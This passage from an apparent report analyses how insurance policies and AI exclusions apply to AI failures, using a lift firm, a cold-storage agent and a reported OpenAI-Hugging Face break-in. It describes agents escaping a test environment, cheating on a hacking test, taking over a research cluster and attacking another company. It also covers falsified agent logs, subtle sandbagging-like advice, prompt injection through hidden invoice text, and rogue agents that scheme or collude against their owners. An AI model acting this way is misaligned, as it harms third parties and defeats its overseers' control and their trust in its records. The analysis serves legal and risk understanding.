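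Insurers and policyholders litigated for years over the words "sudden and accidental" in the old pollution exclusion, which suggests that narrower wording in AI exclusions could also lead to disputes. A phrase such as "deceptive or misaligned" would probably cause more of them, because a chemical leak at least leaves physical evidence of how it began.

Customers may benefit from a simple rule too. A firm that knows its policy excludes AI accidents can look for separate cover before one happens. It could not know what its policy covered if that depended on a model's hidden goals. Trout and colleagues call writing exclusions a "healthy market correction" that creates certainty and removes risks insurers had not priced properly.

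Under the broad wording, the parties can still argue over whether a system is generative and how closely it was linked to the injury. But judges have decades of decisions about links to cars, guns and assaults, and almost none about a neural network's goals. The broad wording therefore seems to simplify at least the coverage dispute. A passenger who sues the model's developer for a defective product may still need to examine the model.

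### The case against it

Because ISO's exclusion is so simple, it treats trivial and serious failures the same way. If a passenger is hurt in lift 4, the exclusion can apply equally whether an email assistant mistyped "do not use lift 4" as "do now use lift 4" or a model knew the lift was unsafe and hid the fact, though the second failure is far more worrying.

Harrington, writing in the insurance magazine Rough Notes, compares wording like Berkley's to an exclusion for any use of a computer by anyone, which would make a policy close to useless. The comparison overstates the current effect, because most businesses still have many accidents that don't involve AI.

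Insurance usually treats human failures differently depending on their cause. A CGL policy covers an employee's careless mistake but not an injury that the policyholder intended, and a crime policy covers certain thefts by staff. A lift firm may therefore have a different claim if its technician fakes a test than if the technician forgets it. If an AI agent does the work, CG 40 47 can exclude an injured passenger's claim without anyone considering why the agent failed.

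The wording also gives customers no reason to choose safer systems. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that special training had cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. They cautioned that part of the improvement might come from the model recognising that it was being tested. A lift firm would presumably still prefer the trained model, but under ISO's exclusion it would lose the same coverage with either version, even if it had paid more for the safer one.

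An insurer can answer that it could leave CG 40 47 off the policy of a lift firm that tests its agents carefully and attach it to a careless competitor's. Safety would then be judged before the sale, when both sides can discuss it, instead of in court. This is the best reply to the complaint about incentives, but it rewards safety bluntly, because the firm gets either all of its AI cover or none. There is also little public evidence that underwriters do this.

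Exclusions may also hurt insurers, because an insurer that pays no AI claims gathers little data about which failures are common and which precautions work. Without that data, it will find it hard to offer cover later. Trout and colleagues describe exclusions as a market exit "with no clear path to re-entry". The head of AI insurance at the reinsurer Munich Re expects "repurchase demand" from companies that want their lost coverage back. If enough companies buy it, the insurers that sell it will gather data that the others lack.

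Both sides can be right, because one is concerned with the cost of settling a claim and the other with the number of accidents. A broad exclusion is a sensible way to keep expensive technical disputes out of court, but it is a poor guide to what makes an AI system dangerous or which failures insurers think matter.

### When nobody can prove that AI was involved

The insurer generally has to show that the exclusion more likely than not applies. This is easy with the lift agent, because the log records which software made the entry.

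Suppose a planner at the firm asks a chatbot how often to replace brake pads and copies the answer into a spreadsheet. The interval is slightly too long, and two years later a brake fails. By then the planner has left and the chat history is gone. The insurer finds a worn brake and a schedule with an employee's name on it. If the insurer cannot show that a generative system supplied the figure, the exclusion does not apply, and the insurer pays as it would for any other bad schedule.

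The insurer would pay even if the long interval was not an innocent mistake. Alignment researchers worry that a misaligned model could repeatedly give advice that is slightly worse than it should be and looks like ordinary error. People might never suspect the model of causing this kind of harm, so the harm could stay covered by default. The insurer has a much better case for applying the exclusion when a chatbot invents an absurd figure and the conversation is still on the screen. The exclusion may therefore work best against the failures that are easiest to notice, although no insurer designed it that way.

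The insurer can investigate, because a CGL policy requires the policyholder to cooperate. It can ask for software invoices and account records and interview the planner's colleagues. Indirect evidence could be enough, for instance if the planner had used the chatbot for every other schedule that year. If the firm deleted its records after the accident to hide the use of AI, a court might let a jury assume that the records would have helped the insurer. None of this helps much if the firm honestly does not know where the figure came from.

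Wording like Berkley's, which extends to "alleged" use of AI, doesn't help with harm that leaves no trace, because a plaintiff won't allege AI use that they don't suspect.

Better records from the agents themselves could help. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes that insurers price their cover using traces of an agent's actions, such as what data it could reach, what it changed or deleted, and how easily someone could reverse the damage. The researchers compared their categories of loss with 10,037 public cyber incidents, and all but one incident fitted at least one category. They stress that this does not show how often agents will cause such losses. They would leave out physical accidents unless the agent controls the relevant digital system, as it does in the lift example but not in the copied-figure example.

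An agent may also make its own records unreliable, as some of the transcripts in METR's investigation show. This would matter less under ISO's exclusion than under a clause that depended on the reason for the failure, where the parties would be relying on the agent's own account of what it did. Even a false log entry proves that an agent was at work, and if the entry led to the injury, ISO's wording lets the insurer use it as part of its case. This is another practical argument for the broad wording.

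If the lift firm buys a separate policy for harm caused by AI, the burden of proof reverses, and the firm has to prove that AI caused the harm. For the worn brake, its ordinary policy might pay because the insurer could not prove that AI was involved, but its AI policy would not, because the firm could not prove it either. For the false log entry, the evidence would support a claim on the AI policy instead of the ordinary one.

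### An attempt to map the market

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with a combined total of 26 insurance products, existing types of policy and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people separately judged whether public material showed that the insurer expressly covered the threat, expressly excluded it, or left the matter unclear. AI tools helped find sources, but people made the final decisions.

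In about two thirds of the combinations they found no relevant position. The other 461 divided as follows:

| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative coverage | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The first figure is based on what insurers advertise, so it does not mean that they would pay for half of all AI losses. If a product's web page said that it covered "hallucination", the usual term for a model's confident false statements, the researchers counted hallucination as covered, whatever the contract said. They chose this rule because anyone can check a public page, while most policies are private. They acknowledge that a count based on policy wording would find substantially less affirmative coverage.

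Berkley's PC 51380 excluded 39 of the 55 threats in this count and ISO's forms excluded only 3, but the gap is misleading. The researchers marked a threat as excluded by ISO's forms only if the published wording directly captured it, and they warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" would include many more. The total of 3 also seems hard to reconcile with their general rule, which was to mark a threat as excluded wherever an endorsement's AI wording would capture it. Berkley's definition of AI is wider than ISO's, but a lift firm with CG 40 47 may also have lost coverage for some of the other 52 threats.

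The threat closest to misalignment is "rogue agents". Leung and colleagues found that five AI insurance products purportedly covered it, while technology E&O and directors and officers policies neither expressly covered nor excluded it. Three exclusions applied: PC 51380, a separate Berkley exclusion for general liability and other policies, and exclusions in the E&O policies of architects and engineers. The blank entry for ISO reflects the cautious counting. An agent built on a language model very probably meets ISO's definition whether or not it has gone rogue.

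The label "rogue agents" comes from OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe rogue agents as showing "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". In its summary, *OWASP ASI10*, the security company PointGuard AI includes scheming, reward hacking, and agents that copy themselves or work together against their owners. Its example is an agent that deletes a company's backups because this is the most effective way to cut costs.

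A single row of the study combines at least two of the failures in the lift example, reward hacking and deception, so it doesn't show whether any insurer treats them differently. The study divides security problems much more finely, with ten rows for add-on "skills" that extend what an agent can do. Factual error has its own row, labelled hallucination, and insurers claimed to cover it in eight products. No row describes broad misbehaviour after narrow training. The nearest is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, but OpenAI's models came to favour goblins without any attack.

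Goal misgeneralisation also has no row of its own. It is easy to confuse with "model drift", which has one. A model drifts when the world changes and its performance declines, as when a brake-wear model trained on old lifts makes worse predictions about new ones. A system whose goal has misgeneralised may be as skilled as before but apply that skill to the wrong task. An insurer that guarantees a model's accuracy could measure drift with ordinary performance statistics, but those statistics might not reveal goal misgeneralisation.

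The choice of catalogue is reasonable for a study of insurance, because underwriters already use security lists when they assess customers. But it means the study measures how insurers advertise their products against threats named by security specialists. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the same 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Insurers advertised seven products as covering model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, but only three as covering deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift may be rare, but it is also gradual, so some companies may have suffered losses from it without connecting them to a model.

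## Who pays when an AI agent acts outside its instructions?

An insurer that relies on an AI exclusion rarely needs to know why an agent went wrong. Without an exclusion, coverage often depends on whether the agent had permission for what it did and whether a person was behind it. Insurers wrote the policy terms that decide these questions with dishonest people and careless employees in mind, rather than AI agents.

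It also matters whether the loss came from a company's own agent making a mistake, an outsider tricking that agent, or an attacker using another agent against the company. Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that agents can cause serious losses without any break-in, which makes policies designed around break-ins a poor fit.

Suppose a cold-storage company keeps food for restaurants. Its AI agent pays suppliers, sends the restaurants stock reports and adjusts the freezers. The company has crime, cyber, E&O and CGL policies, none with an AI exclusion.

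### The company's own agent makes a mistake

If an agent misreads an invoice and sends $80,000 to a supplier that has just gone bankrupt, the crime policy will not pay, because it covers theft and fraud and neither occurred. The policy's cover for dishonest employees would not apply even if the agent had knowingly broken the payment rules, since standard crime forms define an employee as a natural person.

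Cyber policies typically cover "unauthorised access" to a computer system. If an AI agent logs in to a restaurant's ordering system with a password the restaurant gave it and deletes a month of orders by mistake, the insurer can argue that the restaurant authorised the access. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a criminal case, would help the insurer. The US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his purpose.

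Some cyber policies cover unauthorised *use* of a system, or accidental system failures, as well as unauthorised access. If a policy covers only unauthorised access, the company has a better claim when its agent takes a manager's password and enters a part of the system it had no permission to enter than when the agent misuses access it was given. An unauthorised act like taking the password can bring a loss within a cyber policy's cover, but it can also remove cover for a fire under LMA5400, the London property clause.

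E&O policies cover mistakes in "professional services", which the policy usually describes in a line or two. If the agent underreports a restaurant's stock and the restaurant cancels a banquet, the policy should pay because the loss comes from a service the company sells. Daniel Woods, a researcher at the cyber insurer Coalition, says in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that businesses with E&O cover may be able to claim for some incorrect chatbot outputs even if their cyber cover does not expressly include AI incidents.

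The claim is harder to win if the agent takes on work that nobody gave it. Suppose it starts telling restaurants which expired food is still safe to serve. The company has never sold food safety advice, and its policy describes its services as storage and stock reporting. The insurer would argue that the advice was not one of those services. The company could answer that the advice appeared in its stock reports, so the agent performed an insured service badly. That answer is reasonable if the advice was a stray sentence in a report, but less so if the agent set up a separate advice line.

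Errors and omissions (E&O) cover for AI agents' mistakes may also shrink. Fenwick reports that some insurers are declining to cover liability for AI outputs. Others list the AI risks they cover, which can leave the customer uninsured for anything not on the list.

If diners eat the expired food and fall ill, their claims fall under the CGL policy because they have suffered bodily injury. The agent's lack of permission matters much less for these claims, although the insurer may dispute whether the harm was accidental. The policy covers few non-physical losses. The standard form does not count electronic data as tangible property, so it does not cover the restaurant's deleted orders. The form also excludes damage to other people's property in the policyholder's care. If the agent let a freezer warm up, the policy could therefore cover a diner's illness but not the spoiled food.

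### An outsider tricks the agent

A thief might email a company an invoice containing hidden instructions for its AI agent to send $80,000 to his account. This is called prompt injection. If the agent pays, the company can claim under the computer fraud cover in its crime policy. That cover usually requires the loss to result "directly" from the use of a computer.

Courts have disagreed about whether a loss is direct when thieves trick employees by email. In 2018 the Second Circuit held that a crime policy covered the software company Medidata, which had lost about $4.8 million, even though its own staff had made the transfer. Two years earlier the Fifth Circuit had ruled against the oil company Apache, because the fraudulent email was only one step towards payments that Apache itself had authorised. If an AI agent reads hidden text and sends the money without any person making a decision,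 the loss looks more direct than in either case.

The requirement that a person be deceived may cause more trouble. Many crime policies cover payments induced by fraud only under a separate "social engineering" clause, which often has a low limit and applies when an employee relies in good faith on a false instruction. No employee relied on this instruction directly. The company could argue that its accounts manager relied on the thief indirectly by trusting the agent, but that reading is strained if she never saw the invoice.

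The insurer could also cite *Universal American Corp. v. National Union* (2015). A health insurer had lost more than $18 million to claims for medical care that nobody had provided, and its policy covered the "fraudulent entry" of data into its computers. New York's highest court held that the words applied to hackers, not to authorised users who submitted false information. Suppliers have permission to send invoices, so the thief's invoice looks like false information too. The company's best reply is that the hidden text gave an instruction to the company's software, which is closer to hacking than to misinforming someone about a debt.

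A similar argument would arise under the cyber policy if the thief got the agent to send him customers' records. The company should usually win, unless its policy defines access narrowly, because a thief who tricks an agent into handing over records has still gained access without permission. The insurer could respond that he never logged in, and could cite Zhu, who lists prompt injection among the ways to suffer a loss without a network breach.

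### An attacker's agent strikes the company

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack that it named JadePuffer and described as the first run from start to finish by an AI agent. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026), a language model broke into an exposed server, collected credentials, and then encrypted and wiped a company's production database.

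Even if the victim's cyber policy required a human attacker, the insurer could hardly deny that there was one. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that the agent did not carry out every step of the attack and made it simpler for a "threat actor". Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) describes the agent as autonomous "after initial deployment", so someone deployed it, and that person is still an attacker even if the agent then acted on its own.

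The more practical issue is which part of the policy pays. The agent displayed its encryption key once and discarded it, so paying a ransom could not have recovered the data. Artzt and deVadoss conclude in *Agentic AI and the law* that the loss falls under cover for lost data and business interruption, not cover for extortion. That seems right for the database, though the extortion section might still pay for negotiators hired before the company learns the key is gone.

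Artzt and deVadoss also treat the destruction as a notifiable breach and a source of third-party claims, even if the agent never copied the data. The agent said it had, but Sysdig's researchers found no evidence that it did. European data protection law supports Artzt and deVadoss, because it counts the unlawful destruction of personal data as a breach. Many American states require notice only if someone acquired or accessed the data, so before notifying its customers, an American company might want to know more about what the agent did.

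The agent got in through a flaw that already had a fix and used credentials that nobody had ever changed. These lapses could cause the victim more trouble with its insurer than the attacker being software. Insurers ask about security before they sell cyber cover, and in 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy over the customer's answers about login security. The customer agreed to give it up.

If an insurer added ISO's AI exclusion to a cyber policy, the victim of an attack could lose its cover because the attacker used generative AI, since the exclusion's wording does not depend on who used it. Cyber insurers do not seem to be adding such exclusions. Fenwick calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now, and reports that some insurers have added endorsements confirming that they cover AI-driven attacks.

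### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents attacked an unrelated company while trying to cheat on a hacking test, but OpenAI had not intended to attack anyone.

Neither company's insurance policies are public, so any account of what they would cover is based on typical policy wording. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* notes that Hugging Face had not disclosed an insurance claim. No claim by OpenAI appears to be public either.

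Coverage would depend heavily on what OpenAI had permitted. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that OpenAI told its models to hack, but did not tell them to leave the test or break into another company. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had left some safeguards off to measure the models' hacking ability.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents used working credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and were already exposed on the public internet. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. The agents obtained limited private data, and some copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI described their conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

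### Would the victims' cyber policies pay?

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. Cyber policies generally cover investigation and restoration, but often not improvements, so Hugging Face itself might have to pay for its additional guardrails and better alerts.

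Hugging Face's claim should not fail because the credentials were valid. The restaurant had given the cold-storage company's agent a password, whereas nobody gave OpenAI's agents the Hugging Face credentials. Someone who finds a house key in the street does not have permission to enter the house. The agents' own remarks about exceeding their task would also help Hugging Face, though a court could reach the same conclusion without them.

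It is less clear whether the policy would require a human intruder. According to Insurance Business, most current cyber policies require an unauthorised human actor or malicious code that a human deployed, and the break-in does not clearly meet either condition. Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers assessing whether a rogue agent fits their description of a cyber criminal.

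If the policy covers any "unauthorised access", Hugging Face is very likely covered. If it requires access by an unauthorised "person", Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was that person, since the law often treats a company as a person and OpenAI was running the agents. The insurer would reply that OpenAI didn't choose the target or know of the attack. Hugging Face seems to have the better argument, because courts resolve doubtful wording in the customer's favour, but its claim would be much harder to win if the policy expressly required a *human* attacker.

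There is also a practical objection to covering only attacks directed by a human. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew which model was responsible, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20. A company under attack has to hire investigators at once. Cyber insurance would be much less useful if the customer had to pay them whenever they found that no human had directed the intruder.

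If Hugging Face's insurer paid, it could normally try to recover the money from OpenAI. Policies usually forbid the customer from giving up that right after a loss, so Hugging Face would need to be careful about any settlement. The two companies have been cooperating, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI.

OpenAI was also a victim. From July 13 to 19, its agents attacked its internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Many cyber policies cover sabotage by a rogue employee, but an agent probably doesn't count as one. OpenAI could instead claim for unauthorised access to its systems. Its insurer would answer that OpenAI started the agents itself, with reduced safeguards, and that the attack was an experiment gone wrong. But OpenAI had not authorised the agents to take over the cluster, so it would have a reasonable claim, though a weaker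 one than Hugging Face's.

### Would OpenAI's liability policies pay?

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for its costs, as could the owners of four accounts on other services that, according to OpenAI, the agents also accessed. The courts have not settled what such a plaintiff would have to prove. In Douglas, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the law professor Anat Lior describes three approaches: treating AI as a product that may be defective, applying ordinary negligence, or, as Lior favours, making the AI's owner liable regardless of fault, like the owner of an escaped tiger.

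Liability without fault would hurt OpenAI in court but might help it get coverage from its insurers. The plaintiff would not need to allege that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, so an insurer would have fewer allegations to cite when denying coverage.

OpenAI's CGL policy would be of little use. The attack injured nobody, and copied data is not tangible property. Hugging Face might claim for loss of use of its physical servers while it rebuilt them, but the insurer could invoke the data exclusion that defeated Home Depot's claim. OpenAI has a slightly better argument about the private test material, because its own agents published it, whereas hackers took the data in Sony's case. But the privacy cover concerns a *person's* right of privacy, and there is no sign that the test material was about anyone.

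The liability section of a cyber policy is a better fit. It usually covers claims that the policyholder's poor security let its computers harm someone else's. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in an isolated test environment, and they got out. Its insurer could argue that nothing broke. *When AI goes off-script*, from the law firm Browne Jacobson, says that the agent did not malfunction but took the most efficient route to its objective. That may well be true, but this kind of cover concerns OpenAI's security, which failed when the test environment let the agents out, whatever they were trying to do.

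An E&O policy seems less likely to pay. These policies normally cover services that the policyholder performs for customers, but OpenAI was testing its models for its own purposes. The main model in the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI could argue that testing is a necessary part of the services it sells, but that argument would make nearly everything a technology company does a professional service.

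The timing could cause further disputes. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for 2 Months Before Major Hack* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the agents were hijacking Hugging Face accounts as early as May. Cyber and E&O policies usually apply to claims that arrive during the policy period, unless the policyholder already knew of the problem when the period began. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI says the leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 did not know the significance of what the team had seen. If OpenAI had renewed a policy on July 1, its insurer would want to know which staff knew about the agents' activity by then, since many policies count only the knowledge of senior staff. The insurer and OpenAI could also dispute whether hundreds of agents caused one loss or many.

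### California's suit

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, 2026. The suit is the largest known proceeding against the company over the incident, and insurance may not cover the remedies the state seeks. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a court to order it to change its practices and give up profits from them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on the state's unfair competition law.

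A California statute forbids insurers from paying penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the state's unfair competition or false advertising laws, and from defending such suits. In *Adir International v. Starr Indemnity* (2021), the Ninth Circuit enforced the statute against a retailer that wanted its insurer to pay its lawyers. If California law governs OpenAI's policies, OpenAI will probably have to pay for most or all of its defence in such a suit, whether or not its policies mention AI.

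Insurance might still matter for the cost of abatement, or removing the alleged danger. But in 2022 a California appeals court held that insurers did not have to pay the food company ConAgra's share of a fund to clean up lead paint. California bars insurance for wilful acts, and a company that ConAgra had taken over had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The state similarly alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". OpenAI could reply that it never intended its models to attack anyone and had tried to isolate them.

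The complaint could also hurt OpenAI's position in private suits, because it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public response may not help with its insurers either. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman objects that the state has singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The objection to unequal treatment is fair, but it also suggests to an insurer that the whole industry knew the risk, although OpenAI may have learned much about it only after the attack.

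Insurance may be more likely to cover other states' actions. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke its consumer protection laws. A group of states had already sent a letter demanding that OpenAI stop the testing that led to the hack. Some policies pay for lawyers during an investigation, and many treat a written demand as a claim even if it does not ask for money. OpenAI may therefore have needed to notify its insurers in August, three months before California sued.

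### How the AI exclusions would change the result

OpenAI's commercial general liability (CGL) policy covered very little of the Hugging Face loss, and ISO's CG 40 47 exclusion would probably remove that coverage. The exclusion would matter far more if agents broke into a hospital and disabled equipment that a patient needed. ISO's CG 40 48 would remove the weak privacy argument for coverage. CG 35 08, the form for products and finished work, would probably have no effect.

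Berkley's exclusion PC 51380 would remove coverage for a suit by investors against OpenAI's directors over the break-in. If Hugging Face's cyber policy used the same wording, Hugging Face would probably lose its cover too, because the exclusion applies to anyone's use of AI.

Hamilton's exclusion applies only if someone used generative AI, and OpenAI's test would count. The unnamed insurer's version applies only if the insured used it, which would seem to protect Hugging Face if its policy had that clause. But Hugging Face used language models to help detect the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Because the clause covers claims "in any way involving" such use, an insurer could argue that Hugging Face triggered the exclusion by investigating the attack. That would be a poor argument, since its use of AI only limited the damage, but a customer would be wise to have the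 wording changed.

### Covered, excluded or disputed

The table assumes typical wording and no AI exclusion unless it mentions one. "Clearly excluded" includes losses that the policy never covered.

| Outcome | Loss | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly covered | A restaurant loses money because the company's agent underreports its stock | E&O |
| Clearly covered | A diner falls ill because the company's agent let a freezer warm up | CGL, in states where an unintended injury is an accident |
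| Clearly covered | An attacker's agent destroys a database, as in the Sysdig case | Cyber, if the victim described its security honestly |
| Clearly excluded | The company's agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake | Crime |
| Clearly excluded | The company's agent deletes a customer's data | CGL |
| Clearly excluded | California wins civil penalties from OpenAI under its unfair competition law | Any policy that California law governs |
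| Clearly excluded | Investors sue OpenAI's directors over the break-in | Directors and officers, with Berkley's PC 51380 |
| Disputed | The company's agent deletes data using a password it was given | Cyber |
| Disputed | The company's agent gives advice that the company does not sell | E&O |
| Disputed | Hidden text in an invoice makes the company's agent pay a thief | Crime |
| Disputed | Hugging Face claims its investigation and repair costs | Cyber, if the wording requires a person or a human attacker |
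| Disputed | Hugging Face sues OpenAI for those costs | OpenAI's cyber liability cover |

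## What happens when many AI systems fail together?

OpenAI ran all of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a plaintiff would know whom to sue. Other failures could involve many companies. A flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of businesses that have nothing else in common. Agents that belong to different businesses could also cause harm by interacting, even if each did what its owner wanted.

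Insurers usually write policies for cases in which one policyholder's conduct leads to one event that causes a loss. If a shared model is flawed, losses occur together, and it is hard to say how many events there were. It is also hard to say whose conduct caused the harm when it results from agents interacting.

### One flaw, many customers

Insurers depend on most of their customers not having a loss at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 AI loss in a given year. On average the insurer pays $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $14 million, so a modest reserve is enough. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and a single flaw would cause them all a loss at once. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion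 in the other.

The real market lies between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80% of the business market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. They give the example of a 2025 update that, with no attacker or breakdown involved, made OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering. OpenAI reversed the update a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions.

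The danger is lower because the large providers each run several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a second provider ready. But a second provider helps more with an outage than with bad answers, because a firm notices at once when a model stops responding but may take months to notice that its answers have become worse.

Firms that use different models can also suffer losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues say this could happen through hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another, flaws in the protocols that nearly all agents use, or court rulings that suddenly widen liability. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues think the risk of simultaneous AI losses is currently low or manageable, but they expect this to change quickly.

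Insurers already cover hurricanes, which also hit many customers at once. Leung and colleagues argue that a model failure is harder to insure because it has no outside trigger, such as a named storm, and no obvious scale of severity. They think a premium that reflected the worst case would be more than any customer would pay, and they found no publicly described product that covers the combined loss from such a failure. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has also said that insurers cannot afford a model provider's mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to Asianet Newsable.

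### One event or a thousand?

When one policyholder faces many similar claims, an aggregation clause determines whether they count as one loss. This affects how the policy applies the limit and the retention, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays.

Suppose a payroll company uses an AI agent to file its clients' tax forms. After the provider updates the underlying model, the agent starts to misapply a rule, and 1,000 clients each claim $40,000 from the payroll company, for a total of $40 million. The payroll company's errors and omissions (E&O) policy pays up to $5 million per event and has no overall cap.

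| Retention per event | Insurer pays if the claims are separate events | Insurer pays if they are one event |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Nothing | $5 million |
| $10,000 | $30 million | $5 million |

With a $50,000 retention, each separate claim falls below the retention, so the insurer pays nothing. If the claims count as one event, the company pays the retention once and the remaining loss far exceeds the $5 million limit, so the insurer pays the full limit. With a $10,000 retention, the insurer pays $30,000 on each of 1,000 separate claims, or $30 million in total, but only $5 million if they count as one event.

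With a retention of $35,000, the insurer pays the same amount whether there was one event or a thousand. The payroll company will argue for one event if the retention is higher than that, and for a thousand if it is lower. Many policies also cap the total the insurer pays in a year. With a $5 million annual cap and a $10,000 retention, the company would receive $5 million either way.

Under one rule of interpretation, doubtful wording counts against the insurer. If the word "event" is ambiguous, a court that follows this rule could reach the odd result of finding one event under the policy with the high retention and a thousand under an identically worded policy with the low retention.

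Courts have long disputed what counts as one event. Trout and colleagues point out that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The leaseholder had about $3.5 billion of cover per event. In 2004, one jury decided the attacks were a single event for insurers whose policy form grouped losses from a "series of similar causes", while another decided they were two events for insurers that had left the term undefined.

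In 1996 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, described an event as something that happens at a particular time, in a particular place and in a particular way, and treated a cause as a looser idea. The model update happened at a particular time, but the agent filed the wrong forms over several months for clients in different cities. A clause that groups losses by cause would therefore probably unite the payroll claims, while one that groups them by event might not. Trout and colleagues think that tests based on time and physical closeness don't suit digital losses well, and that insurers may need to specify what unites a set of AI errors.

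It would be difficult to trace the claims to a common source if the provider had changed nothing. Suppose the model had always misapplied a tax rule in 2% of cases, apparently at random. The insurer could attribute all the errors to one weakness in the model, but a model's tendency to make mistakes would link almost any set of claims, including next year's. It seems more sensible to require a specific common source, such as an update or a faulty set of training data.

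An aggregation clause also works only within one policy. If the 1,000 clients had used the model themselves, each would have had its own policy, with its own retention and $5 million limit, and no clause in those policies could cap the insurer's total payout. The insurer would have to rely on reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, and the reinsurance contract would have its own definition of an event.

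### Excluding the model provider's failures

ISO's CG 40 47 endorsement excludes generative AI from general liability policies altogether, including when many injuries happen at once. It doesn't affect the payroll clients' purely financial losses, which fall under errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. For policies meant to cover AI, Trout and colleagues propose a narrower exclusion for failures of the upstream model, such as outages, systemic defects and hallucinations. The policyholder would still be covered for its own mistakes in setting up and using the model.

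It is hard to prove which layer failed. The payroll agent's error might have come from the model, from an outdated tax table the company supplied, or from an instruction never to leave a box blank. An investigator would have to give the original prompts to the model without the company's software, then check the company's instructions, the documents the agent looked up, and any data the company used to customise the model. Trout and colleagues say that separating the layers is often impossible without proper logs, and that the exclusion is "effectively unenforceable" unless insurers require customers to keep those logs.

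Even good logs might not settle the matter. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different days, and the provider may have retired the version that made the mistake. The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, so the payroll company would often benefit from this uncertainty. If the model and the old tax table both contributed, the parties would also have to argue about combined causes, as with the undersized beam and the missing bolts.

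The proposal is also broader than its purpose requires. If a model invents one figure in one restaurant's stock report, the mistake comes from upstream but doesn't threaten any insurer's solvency. An insurer could instead cover such errors and set a low coverage limit for failures that affect many customers at once. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to try both limits and exclusions of this sort.

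A customer that loses cover may not be able to recover its losses from the provider. Leung and colleagues describe providers' promises to reimburse customers as narrow and focused on intellectual property claims. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that some of Anthropic's promises have no cap, but a promise without a cap may still cover only a few kinds of claim. If a provider did promise to reimburse all its customers, the combined loss would move from the insurers to the provider.

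### Harm that no single agent causes

Financial markets have already had failures in which programs reacted to one another. In a flash crash, trading programs respond to falling prices by selling, which makes prices fall further. Trout and colleagues expect similar feedback among AI agents. They use a classification with three categories: agents may fail to coordinate, pursue conflicting goals, or cooperate against the people they serve.

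The evidence so far is mostly small in scale. In one experiment that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents received the same scam, and each correctly judged it fake. They then reassured each other instead of checking independently, which left them overconfident about their system's security. Failures of this kind have not yet lasted long or caused catastrophic losses. But Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full time, so the lack of alarming findings is only weakly reassuring.

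Suppose the owners of 40 office buildings each have an AI agent that buys electricity when it is cheap. One winter night the price drops, all 40 agents turn up the heating within a few seconds, and the local grid fails. A nearby man who depends on an electric breathing machine suffers brain damage and sues all 40 owners for $2 million.

His first difficulty is proving liability. Each owner can argue that its agent acted sensibly and that one building's heating alone would have harmed nobody. If the man cannot show that any owner was careless, no liability policy will pay him, although the insurers may have to pay for 40 separate defences.

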